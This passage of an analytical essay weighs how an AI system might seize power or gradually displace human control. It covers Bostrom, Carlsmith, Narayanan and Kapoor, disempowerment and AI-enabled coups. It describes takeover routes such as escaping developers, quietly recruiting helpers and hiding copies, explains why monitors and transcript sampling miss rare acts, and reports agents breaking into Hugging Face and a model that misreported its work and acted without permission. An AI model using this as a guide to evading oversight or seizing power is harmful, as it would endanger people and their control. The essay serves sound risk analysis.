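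Cases where one of these factors was missing help show how much each mattered. In June 1520, before smallpox had struck Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and weapons much like those of Cortés. He found no powerful local ally and no emperor to capture, and only four of the men survived. Afonso de Albuquerque of Portugal took the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men, in a region where disease gave Europeans no advantage. Europeans with superior weapons and planning could evidently take a city without an epidemic, but Malacca was much smaller than the Aztec or Inca empire.

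The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force can bring down a large state by exploiting its divisions, but weak evidence that it could do so without allies. The Tlaxcalans fought for their own reasons, not to make Spain the ruler of Mexico, yet Spain ended up ruling them too. An AI system trying to take power might also need human allies, and it could look for them among people who want to defeat a rival.

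## Whether a more capable machine could take power against resistance

Suppose a machine far more capable than any person seeks power, for whatever reason, and people have noticed and want to stop it. Whether it succeeds depends on its skill, but also on the resources it starts with and the tools its opponents have.

### The case that the machine would win

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six skills that could bring a machine to power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. A machine that started with only the first could use it to gain the other five. He says a machine has a "decisive strategic advantage" once its lead is large enough for it to dominate the world completely. He expects a clever machine to hide its intentions until then, because people could still switch it off.

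A machine is also easy to copy. A country that wants another thousand engineers has to wait some twenty years for them to grow up and study, but anyone with a trained AI system can run as many copies as there are chips for. If a server with eight chips could run 100 copies at once, a million copies would need 80,000 chips, which fit in one large data centre. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) adds that copies may coordinate and share information much better than groups of people do. If the copies all wanted the same outcome, they would not have to quarrel over who rules afterwards, though they might if each cared only about its own score.

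Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, make the strongest claim. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Asked how it would win, they reply that one can often predict the winner without predicting the moves, as when a person plays the best chess program. They describe a scenario in which an AI escapes its developer, gets money, recruits human helpers and releases an engineered disease, but they expect a real takeover to look different.

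The chess comparison is persuasive about skill, but both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A decent club player would beat the best program if the program had only its king and pawns. A machine might be at a similar disadvantage if it began with no money, legal rights or hardware of its own, and its opponents had armies and power stations.

The rules of chess never change, however, while a new technology can give one side in a conflict options that the other did not know existed. No general in 1900 could have prepared his cities for an atomic bomb. But Grace points out that building the bomb took about 100,000 people several years, and that the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten the work. She concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society's weapons research. The chance of a takeover depends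 on how much thinking all the hostile systems do together, and how much of it they devote to gaining power. A million copies of such a machine could do more thinking than the Manhattan Project's staff did, but they would still need comparable factories to build a bomb.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He split the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

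| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
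| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the result as about 5 per cent, then raised it in May 2022 to more than 10 per cent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about a seventh, to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 per cent, doubles the product to 10 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he warned against putting much weight on the numbers.

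Only the fifth premise is about whether power-seeking systems would win. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for it assumes that they have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, so it is not the chance that any given attempt would succeed. If he had been certain that such systems would win, his total would still have been only 13 per cent, because most of his doubt was about whether people would build and use machines that seek power on that scale. Someone who thinks that AI progress since 2021 has settled the first two premises, but keeps his other estimates, would get a total of about 10 per cent.

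Carlsmith expects people to catch and correct many attempts to gain power, and he thinks a frightening failure could lead to new laws or even global bans. Accidents at nuclear power stations helped to turn several countries against nuclear power. But he doubts that early warnings would be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can also better predict which attempts would fail, so fewer incidents could mean that the systems have become safer or just more careful. And some developers may carry on even when everyone knows about the problem, just as emissions are still a problem more than a century after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

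### Whether people can withhold power

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely but deny that it must therefore become more powerful. A bank can employ a brilliant analyst without giving her the keys to the vault. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up too early on keeping power from capable machines, and so rely entirely on giving powerful machines the right goals.

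Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a preset limit, as stock exchanges have halted trading since the Flash Crash of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve them without scrutiny. They expect companies to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest. Uber, for example, had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety.

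They also argue that a machine has to earn trust in small matters first. If a robot sent out for paper clips stole them to save time, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Later, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they added that many limits on a machine's power lie outside the machine, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, making itself more intelligent would not give it a bank account.

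A more capable machine may, however, become better at breaking into systems it has not been given access to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been given no access to the internet or the company's servers, but they gained access to both. Many organisations would have to enforce external limits, and a failure at any one of them could let a machine escape. If 200 organisations each have an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping their systems within bounds for a year, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. A single escape would still fall far short of a takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor want further defences, such as better-protected infrastructure, to stop any system that escapes.

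Letting a machine earn trust in small matters also fails as a safeguard if it behaves well only until it has something to gain by behaving badly. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals while the model can't hide them. That is an advantage, but developers can't yet read those internals well enough to rely on it. Their essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, which is a larger gap. Armed forces are the organisations most likely to give machines weapons, and fear of a rival gives them a reason to do it early.

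### People equipped with AI

Barak and Edelman argue that by the time anyone builds a machine that could plan a takeover, people will have powerful AI of their own, rather than facing the machine unaided as is usually imagined. Much of this AI will have only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or finding bugs in a program. A dangerous machine would have to be stronger than people using all these tools. Barak and Edelman conclude that people would lose control only if, in several key fields, systems with long-term goals were far more useful than any system without them.

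They doubt this for most of Bostrom's list. Hacking, research and economic production are work for engineers, scientists and middle managers, and short-term AI could do that work for people too. They suspect that self-improvement will be limited because better AI will depend mainly on more hardware, which a machine can't create by rewriting its code. People can also check a plan they couldn't have invented, just as undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover.

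An AI system acting alone would still be faster than a person using one. Grace compares this with mental arithmetic. Someone who multiplies quickly in her head may buy cheaper groceries than someone with a calculator, but she has no advantage when choosing a mortgage, because the other person will then bother to use the calculator. Grace therefore expects independent AI systems to have their largest advantage in quick exchanges and fast-changing situations. An attack on computer networks is likely to involve both. People could let their own AI respond without waiting for them, but then they would have to trust it.

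The defenders' AI might have the same faults as the attacker. Suppose that n monitoring systems each miss an attack with probability m, and that with probability f they all share a fault that makes every one of them miss it. The chance that nobody raises the alarm is:

P(all miss) = f + (1 − f) × m^n

Four monitors that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in 10,000 if they failed independently. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared fault makes all four miss an attack, they miss about one in 20, and adding monitors hardly helps. The danger is greatest if the monitors are copies of the attacker or were trained by the same method. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a mild version of this problem when the model they used to read the transcripts kept adopting the attackers' point of view.

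Defenders can reduce f by using monitors from different developers, simpler systems that are less capable but easier to understand, or tools that have no goals. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write far more software with a mathematical proof of security. Such a proof is valid whatever goals the system that found it may have had. But it covers only the properties that somebody specified, and it can't stop an employee from handing over a password.

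### Persuasion

A machine that could talk people into anything would not need to break into much. The best evidence on how close AI has come to that is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI models competed with human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

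The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control chat.

| Persuader | Shift in points |
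|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The AI led because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed participants' opinions more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very bad at noticing the false ones.

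In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

Giving 21 pence of an unexpected pound to a well-known charity is far from obeying a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate willingly. Their prediction therefore still stands, but only because nobody has tested it. Their reason for it, that people are already nearly as persuasive as anything can be, looks weaker now. They did allow that people might fall short through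 lack of patience, which is consistent with an AI that persuades better by writing more.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the first three experiments again, mostly ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. People who talk to an AI every day might be easier to influence permanently, but these experiments did not test that. The participants were also paid to read what a stranger wrote, for a median of 14 minutes in the policy discussions, whereas most people can just stop reading.

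A machine might not need to persuade many people to help it, but approaching millions to find them would be a poor way to prepare a secret takeover. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help it do something dangerous, it could find 1,000 helpers by approaching ten million people. But if only one in 1,000 of the others reported the conversation, the authorities would receive about 10,000 reports. The machine would do better to choose a few people carefully and give them tasks that seemed innocent, which would require money more than skill at persuasion.

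### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that employs Hackenburg and several of his co-authors, also tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the attack, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

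The attack on Hugging Face three months later showed that AI agents can break into a real company with a security team. Of the skills on Bostrom's list, hacking is therefore the one where current evidence best supports those who worry that AI could take power. That evidence bears out Barak and Edelman's forecast that AI would become very good at hacking, but gives less support to their hope that people could use the same skill to keep AI out.

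Whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on who has it first. Suppose a program has 1,000 security flaws, and a defender's AI finds 990 of them. An attacker with the same AI will mostly find flaws the defender has already repaired. An attacker with a better AI may find several of the remaining ten, and one may be enough to break in. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defenders to have the most powerful models early, so they can search their own systems before anyone else does. That works only if the systems' owners install the repairs, and many hospitals and small firms run software that is years out of date.

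Breaking into a computer also doesn't guarantee lasting control of the systems it runs. Criminals have shut down hospital systems many times, and the staff have gone back to pen and paper until technicians restored the data. An AI could keep control for longer by hiding copies of itself on other machines. Carlsmith suggests that people might then have to shut down the internet to get rid of it, and might prefer to put up with it. But the most capable models need expensive servers, so they could run on far fewer machines than an ordinary computer virus.

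### The size of the lead and the number of rivals

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how far ahead the most capable system would be, how many rivals it would have and how much it could do without people. The first of these depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles at a steady rate, a system that is ahead by a given time has an advantage of:

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

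If AI capability doubles every year, a system with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If AI began to improve itself so quickly that capability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would make it about 8,000 times as capable. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the machine would win because they imagine something like the second case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first, in which defenders are never far behind. Nobody can measure exactly what "twice as capable" means, so these figures show only why the speed of progress matters so much.

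Rivals can limit even a system that is well ahead. Grace observes that the argument for an AI takeover would also seem to apply to large companies, which have abilities no individual has and goals that differ from the public's. Companies cause plenty of harm, but governments, courts and competitors have so far kept them from ruling the world. However, companies consist of people, and Carlsmith had already noted in 2021 that human abilities and values limit what a company can do. A company run entirely by machines would not have those limits.

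Having many AI systems would not necessarily protect people either. Chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or country rules it. Carlsmith thinks people would be in a weak position if nearly all the most capable systems sought power and ran most of the economy, even if those systems competed fiercely with one another. Competition would protect people only if some systems sided with them or if the systems at least exposed each other's plans. Whether they would do so depends less on how many systems there are than on how differently their developers trained them.

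### Electricity, chips and repair

The 80,000 chips that might run a million copies would draw 56 megawatts, not counting cooling. People operate the power stations that supply such a data centre, and they could cut off its power in minutes if they knew which data centre it was. A machine that killed or openly fought the people who keep it running would soon stop running.

Without people to repair it, a machine would lose capacity gradually. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), faults interrupted the training of one model on about 16,000 H100s roughly once every three hours, and most were hardware problems. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions automatically, but somebody still had to replace the broken parts. If 10 per cent of a machine's working chips broke each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would still work after ten years. Making new chips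 is much harder than replacing broken ones, because it takes factories that cost billions of dollars and supplies from many countries.

This dependence gives people strong leverage only if they act together. A machine with money could pay one group to do what another refuses, and Carlsmith also lists promises, deception and threats as ways it might obtain human labour. Cutting power to the machine's data centre would hurt people if the centre also handled their payments or hospital records, so they might hesitate until it was too late.

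Robots could eventually remove a machine's dependence on human workers. Carlsmith expects factories, vehicles and weapons to be more automated by the time anyone builds the kind of systems he describes, and a machine could more easily control a factory that needs no workers. A machine would have good reason to wait until robots can maintain power stations and build chips. But waiting is risky too, because developers keep replacing their models with newer ones. A machine that expects to be retired within a year can't wait ten years for robot repair crews, unless it has hidden a copy of itself or expects its successor to pursue the same goal.

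## How people could hand over power without a fight

A machine could gain power without robots or hidden copies of itself if people willingly handed it their decisions. People already let software set prices, screen job applicants and choose which news others see. When they delegate decisions this way, the software makes them but people keep formal authority over them. People can take a decision back as long as they notice when something goes wrong and can manage without the software.

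*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from a permanent loss of power. People have lost power for good only if they have no real influence over society's direction and no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on machines is not enough. Almost everyone in a rich country depends on the electricity grid, for example, but voters can still replace the government that regulates it.

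Competition can make delegation hard to reverse, even if everybody involved would rather stay in control. Suppose a job takes a person w hours, a machine does it s times as fast, and a person needs r hours to review the result. Compared with a firm that reviews nothing, a firm that reviews everything takes longer by a factor of:

(w/s + r) / (w/s) = 1 + rs/w

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and checking a machine's work on it takes one hour. If the machine is ten times as fast as a person, review doubles the total time. If it is a hundred times as fast, review makes the total 11 times as long, because the work takes only six minutes and the review still takes an hour. By then the machine probably makes fewer mistakes too, so each hour of review finds fewer of them and is harder to justify to a manager who wants to cut costs.

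The pressure can start well before machines compete with people on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with other people who have AI assistants. It also argues that deferring to AI isn't always a loss of power. Someone who follows a satnav to a place she wants to visit gives up nothing important, but she would lose something if an AI gave her a false picture of the world or led her to value judgments that were not really her own.

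### Who reads what the agents write

Anthropic gave a figure of 30,000 agents for one of its internal platforms in September 2026. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens (words or word fragments) a second and a person reads 5, which is about 225 words a minute. To read everything as it appears, the company would need this many people at once:

30,000 × 50 / 5 = 300,000

The agents also work nights and weekends, so the company would need about 1.26 million readers, each working 40 hours a week, to cover all 168 hours. Real agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed they would keep 30,000 people reading at all times, and those people might not understand what they read.

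Suppose the company has 300 readers on duty, a thousandth of what it needs. They could read a random sample of the transcripts. If k transcripts contain a certain kind of misconduct and the readers see a share f of all transcripts, the chance that they come across at least one of the k is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a company checks a random 0.1 per cent of agents, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding something that 3,000 agents do. The chance falls to 50 per cent for something done by 700 agents, about the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, and to 0.1 per cent for something done by a single agent. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover bad habits but a poor way to catch a rare act that does great harm. The company can improve its chances by always checking certain actions, such as payments or the use of passwords, if it knows which actions are dangerous.

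Another AI model could summarise the agents' output. An agent working all day at 50 tokens a second produces about 3.2 million words, as much as 32 long novels, and the summary could be only 3,200 words long. Even if everything important fitted, the summarising model would decide what was important. That would give it some power over its readers' decisions, like that of a civil servant who writes a minister's briefings. The model might also share the agents' faults, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

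The company could also check only the results, which is how most people judge a plumber. Checking results works well in programming and mathematics, but not for decisions whose results take years to appear. It also misses harm done along the way. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct answer to their task, so a company that checked only the answers would have passed them.

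The head of a large company reads almost nothing her employees write, and she still runs the company. But she relies on thousands of people who notice one another's mistakes and may refuse an outrageous order or report it. If AI agents replaced those people, she would lose this protection.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence through many small acts of delegation, without any AI system seizing power. They observe that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people. That dependence disappears as AI takes over the work. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises what Kulveit and colleagues expect in each domain.

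In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the managers who decide what to make and buy. People lose their wages and their power to strike. A company that still insists on human decisions falls behind those that don't.

Culture used to depend on people to produce it and pass it on. A belief that led its followers to stop working or eating would die out with them. AI systems can produce and spread such beliefs without suffering the consequences. They could also produce most of what people read and watch, and some of it would exploit human weaknesses because that holds people's attention.

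The state needs citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and carry out its orders, so it has a reason to keep them fairly content. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have less reason to. Some oil-rich states already depend little on their citizens' taxes. Elections could continue while politicians first asked AI systems which laws to pass, then had the systems draft the laws, and finally asked them what the laws mean.

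A loss of influence in one domain makes losses in others harder to correct. People without income have less political influence, and a government that does not need them has less reason to protect their income. If most of what they read favors handing over decisions, they may not object to either loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle within government. Officials come to see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more decisions to machines. They lose the expertise to challenge those decisions, so further delegation looks even more sensible. In the end, people still have the vote and formal authority but no longer have actual power.

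*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Legally that is probably right, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting will still change much, even if people keep the right to vote. A new government will struggle to change course if it depends on the last government's AI systems to write its laws and run its ministries.

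### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines domain by domain the argument that people could gradually lose power to AI without a fight. He finds it convincing mainly where AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what people want, or where a few people end up with power over the rest.

Davidson points out that people who lose their wages may still own the companies. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. If machines earn wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to little more than the machines' running costs, or governments could tax the wages at over 50 per cent and give the money to people. He accepts that ownership would be very unequal.

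Defenders of the paper reply that property is secure only as long as the state enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends would have no other way to support herself. People would therefore become more dependent on the state just as its need for them fell. Income can also belong in name to someone who has no say in how it is spent. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to it.

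The British example is partly evidence against a peaceful handover. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was driven from the throne. Later kings gave up their remaining powers more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James. This looks more like a takeover followed by surrender than a slow drift that nobody noticed.

Davidson argues that even if AI produced nearly all culture, people with money would still decide what sells. He also expects people harmed by bad content to do visibly worse than others, which would lead people to imitate those who weren't harmed. The defenders answer that culture shapes what people want to buy. Both effects exist today, and nobody has shown which would be stronger.

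Davidson's best objection is that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have little reason to let themselves lose control if their AI systems honestly warned them it was about to happen. He guesses that everyone losing power, even with AI systems that do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

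Some of these leaders might agree to give up control later in exchange for being rich and powerful for the rest of their lives. Others may have less freedom than they seem to, because someone who nominally runs a large organisation often has to serve its interests to keep the job. This is more plausible for a chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss than for a dictator.

Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true, but even machines that decided well would rule people if people could not take the decisions back.

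How much time people would have to react depends on how much faster firms grow without human review. Suppose firms that keep human review start with 90 per cent of a market and grow by 2 per cent a year. If firms without review grow by 4 per cent, they need about 113 years to match them in size. At 12 per cent they need about 23 years, and at 50 per cent less than six. Six years might be too short for a parliament to agree on a law. A century would give people ample time to notice a problem and regulate it, which is one reason Davidson worries less about gradual change than about a sudden seizure of power.

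People may also resist. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing what would speed up disempowerment but not what would slow it down, as if people would do nothing about it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes it less likely that people everywhere would lose power in the same way.

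He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike, too, works only as long as the employer needs the strikers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) expresses this as a condition. Bargaining protects people only as long as:

AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share of resources that people need

Suppose people need 5 per cent of all resources. If the AI would lose 20 per cent by doing without them, it has good reason to let them have their share. If robots reduce that loss to 1 per cent and a conflict would use up another 1 per cent, the AI no longer has that reason, because it would lose 2 per cent to gain 5.

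Economic growth might reduce the share of resources needed to support people. In an economy a hundred times as large, the same standard of living would take only 0.05 per cent of resources, and the condition would hold again. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that an AI could still outbid people for the land, food and energy they need. But it accepts that laws would protect people if the AI remained bound by them after people had lost their bargaining power. The paper's model also assumes that the AI wants those resources for itself, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues don't need.

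### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Until then, Diella had been a digital assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama promised that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella" (bne IntelliNews, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*). He said this would make the tenders incorruptible.

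The law gave Diella no such power. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions, and an IT specialist it interviewed called the system "just a chatbot".

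The government's plans also left the final say to people. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that Diella was to help draft tender terms and check that bidders' documents were complete, while a human procurement expert would review its recommendations at every stage. Rama, too, said he was not delegating final decisions to Diella, as Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports.

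Rama played parliament a video in which the avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025). Opposition members, who disputed the result of that year's election, walked out. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had distracted the opposition, which ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy.

Anti-corruption prosecutors later had the head and deputy head of the state agency that designed Diella placed under house arrest. Digi24 reports that the case includes allegations of rigged public tenders, which Diella was supposed to prevent. The actress whose face and voice the government had used for the avatar sued for 1 million euros, saying she had agreed to play an assistant on a website, not a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported in March that a court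 in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to go ahead.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep their titles while machines make the decisions. Albania gave Diella a title but left the decisions to people, so Diella is hardly evidence that machines are taking over government. It does show how using a machine can obscure who is responsible. The opposition asked whether the police would arrest the programmer or someone else if Diella made a mistake or helped with a fraud. The required human review could also become a formality. If the procurement expert started approving recommendations without reading them, Diella would in effect be making the decisions, though no law had given it that power.

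### Rule by the machines' owners

Davidson's main worry is that a few people could end up ruling everyone else, and a few companies already own most of the AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The 2025 share is about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed by then.

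OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, and much of Google's capacity is not available to Google DeepMind (Epoch AI, 2026). The cloud companies could in principle cut off a developer, but they would lose a large customer, and the developer could try to rent elsewhere. Five companies own most of the chips, but they compete for customers, and ownership alone does not let them rule anyone. The danger would be greater if they acted together or if a government took control of them.

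*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. At present even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who obey. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, and fails if any one of them refuses. Its chance of success is only 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Real coups can survive a few refusals, but plotters always have to worry about them. They would worry much less if machines that never refused could do the officers' work.

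Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter account of the same analysis, describes leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, even in established democracies. They could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves. Or someone involved in training a model could give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and the model would then serve that person in every ministry that used it. A few people might also keep exclusive access to an AI that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

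To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They advise governments to buy AI for critical tasks from more than one independent supplier. These precautions are sensible, but the leaders they are meant to restrain would often be responsible for carrying them out.

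No such coup has happened, and the analysis assumes AI more capable than any that exists. Even plotters who succeeded could later lose power to the machines. They would have used machines to replace the people who might have disobeyed them, so few people would be left to help if the machines disobeyed.

### The pauses of 2026

People at AI companies have recently shown that they can still stop training their models. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted part of the training of its most advanced models for two weeks (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra and said it was prepared to slow down again if it could not ensure enough control and safety (Standart, *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*).

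At the end of September, OpenAI called off the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at long tasks without human help. But according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), it gave users false accounts of what it had done more often than the previous version did, and it sometimes began tasks without asking permission. OpenAI also introduced a new monitoring system and stricter protection for its tests.

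These decisions to pause are good evidence that AI systems do not yet rule the companies that make them. Managers noticed a problem and held back a more capable product, and no machine prevented them. But the public had no vote, so the pauses do little to address the worry that the owners of these systems will be in control.

The pauses also set companies back less than a serious danger might require. If AI capability doubles every four months, as some estimates of METR's time horizon suggest, a company that stops for two weeks while its rivals carry on falls behind by about 8 per cent. If it stopped for a year, its rivals would be eight times as capable. OpenAI did not abandon its work on GPT-6.1 Astra either. InfoCity reports that the company planned to train the underlying model further and build new GPT-6 models from it. By November, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

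A longer pause would cost each company much less if its rivals paused too. Davidson thinks this could work because there are few leading companies and states, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two companies each gain 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 in that round, and both race from then on. Holding back is better if the probability p that another round follows is high enough:

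p > (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If racing alone for one round brought a lasting lead worth 100, p would have to exceed 97/99, or about 98 per cent. So the companies would find it hardest to cooperate when they believed the next model would decide everything. Even if both wanted a deal, they might not agree on how to share its benefits.

A government could change the calculation with a fine. If a company that raced alone still gained 100 but had to pay a fine of 96, p would only have to exceed one third. The government would have to find out that the company was racing, and it could not be so dependent on the company's AI that it was afraid to collect the money.
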